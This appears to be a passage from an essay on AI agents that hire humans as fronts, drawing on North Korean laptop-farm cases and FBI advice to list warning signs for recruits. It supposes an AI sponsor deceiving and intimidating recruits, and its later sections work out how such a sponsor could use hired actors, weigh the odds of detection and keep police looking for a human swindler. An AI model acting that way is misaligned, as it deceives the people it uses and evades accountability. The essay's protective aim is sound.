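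Krook is more persuasive about what happens in practice. When nobody can find the user, the hired person may be the only human the police can identify, and they would have a strong incentive to hold him responsible. Krook recommends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind, for users and hired people where the risks are common knowledge. He also thinks courts may come to expect people who work for AI agents to make reasonable enquiries first. Such rules would give recruits a reason to ask questions, but they would do little to help a recruit who believes the client is a man called Daniel Marsh, and he could be punished for believing it.

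### Warning signs for a recruit

The FBI published advice for potential helpers along with the October charges. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes fake job advertisements, often for freelance work, with simple requests such as attending an interview for someone else or keeping a laptop at home. The sponsors look for Americans who are short of money and pay them to appear on camera, confirm false identities, ship packages, and give fingerprints or urine samples. To explain why they can't do these things themselves, some sponsors say they are from East Asia and need a temporary presence in the United States, and others say the war in Ukraine has displaced them. They support these stories with fake companies and official-looking documents.

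Many honest clients would show some of these warning signs. A foundation officer may really live abroad, and a displaced Ukrainian may really need help. A recruit who refused everyone with a foreign address and a good reason for it would turn down a lot of ordinary work.

A request to pretend is much harder to explain. An honest client who can't attend a meeting can sign a power of attorney or send a representative who says whom he represents, like the courier with his letter of introduction. Someone who wants a recruit to sit in an interview as another person, or to tell a stranger that he is the programme officer, needs to deceive the verifier about who has come. An AI sponsor that uses one recruit to reassure another has to ask somebody to do this. Ines might therefore learn more from what the sponsor asks her to do than from anything it does for her. If Marsh asks her to meet a new technician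 in Lyon and introduce herself as Marsh's deputy, the man she met in the café may have been a recruit following a similar request.

Requests that Ines put things in her own name deserve nearly as much care. One rented storage unit may be a convenience, but a storage unit, a company and a bank account together would put her name on every record. The FBI advises people to refuse any request for personal information or account logins in exchange for payment.

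The demands can also grow slowly enough for each to seem reasonable. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that people who host laptops "get kind of hooked on it initially", and that more and more requests follow until they are in too deep. It would help a recruit to decide which requests she would refuse, before several months' income depends on her answer.

Leaving isn't always simple either. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying that North Korean workers have hired people in the United States to go to laptop hosts' homes and intimidate them. The organisers did this from abroad, and an AI that knows its recruits' addresses could try to do the same, despite having no body. The FBI advises calling the police, which is easier for a recruit who stopped early than for one who is afraid of having to explain the last six months.

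Besides phoning the foundation, Ines can protect herself by keeping copies of the messages where the sponsor cannot delete them, since they may be the only evidence that she did not know what the work was for.

### A face that reassures

A stand-in may reduce suspicion, although the argument so far assumes that he creates suspicion or evidence. Most people who ask to meet a client want reassurance about the job, and an hour with a pleasant man may be enough. In Corti and Gillespie's experiments, people tended to assume that whoever spoke the words had also thought of them. In the gold frauds, a courier who could show the right banknote made a false story more convincing.

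The North Korean cases support the same conclusion. The workers who used the names of Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay held jobs at American companies over about three years. Drug tests and fingerprints did not end the scheme, and each clean result gave an employer another reason to stop looking. A verifier who had never asked for a check might have stayed more alert. The FBI now tells companies to use layers of checks throughout a person's employment, because no single sign reliably identifies these workers.

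An AI sponsor has to weigh this reassurance against the risk of being caught. Suppose ten recruits each ask for a meeting, and five leave if the sponsor refuses. If it instead sends actors, and each recruit independently has a 90% chance of being convinced, it can expect to lose only one. But the chance that all ten are convinced is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, leaving a 65% chance that at least one sees through the deception. A recruit who left after a refusal can report only that the client wouldn't meet them, while one who caught an actor can describe a face and give a place and time at which a camera may have recorded it.

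How much a recruit's suspicion matters depends on what she suspects. When Corti and Gillespie had a student speak a chatbot's replies to people who did not expect a machine, few of them suspected one, although most thought she was acting or following a script. A hired actor may therefore hide the fact that the sponsor is an AI even if the recruit realizes he is acting. She would probably report a human swindler, and the police would start by looking for one.
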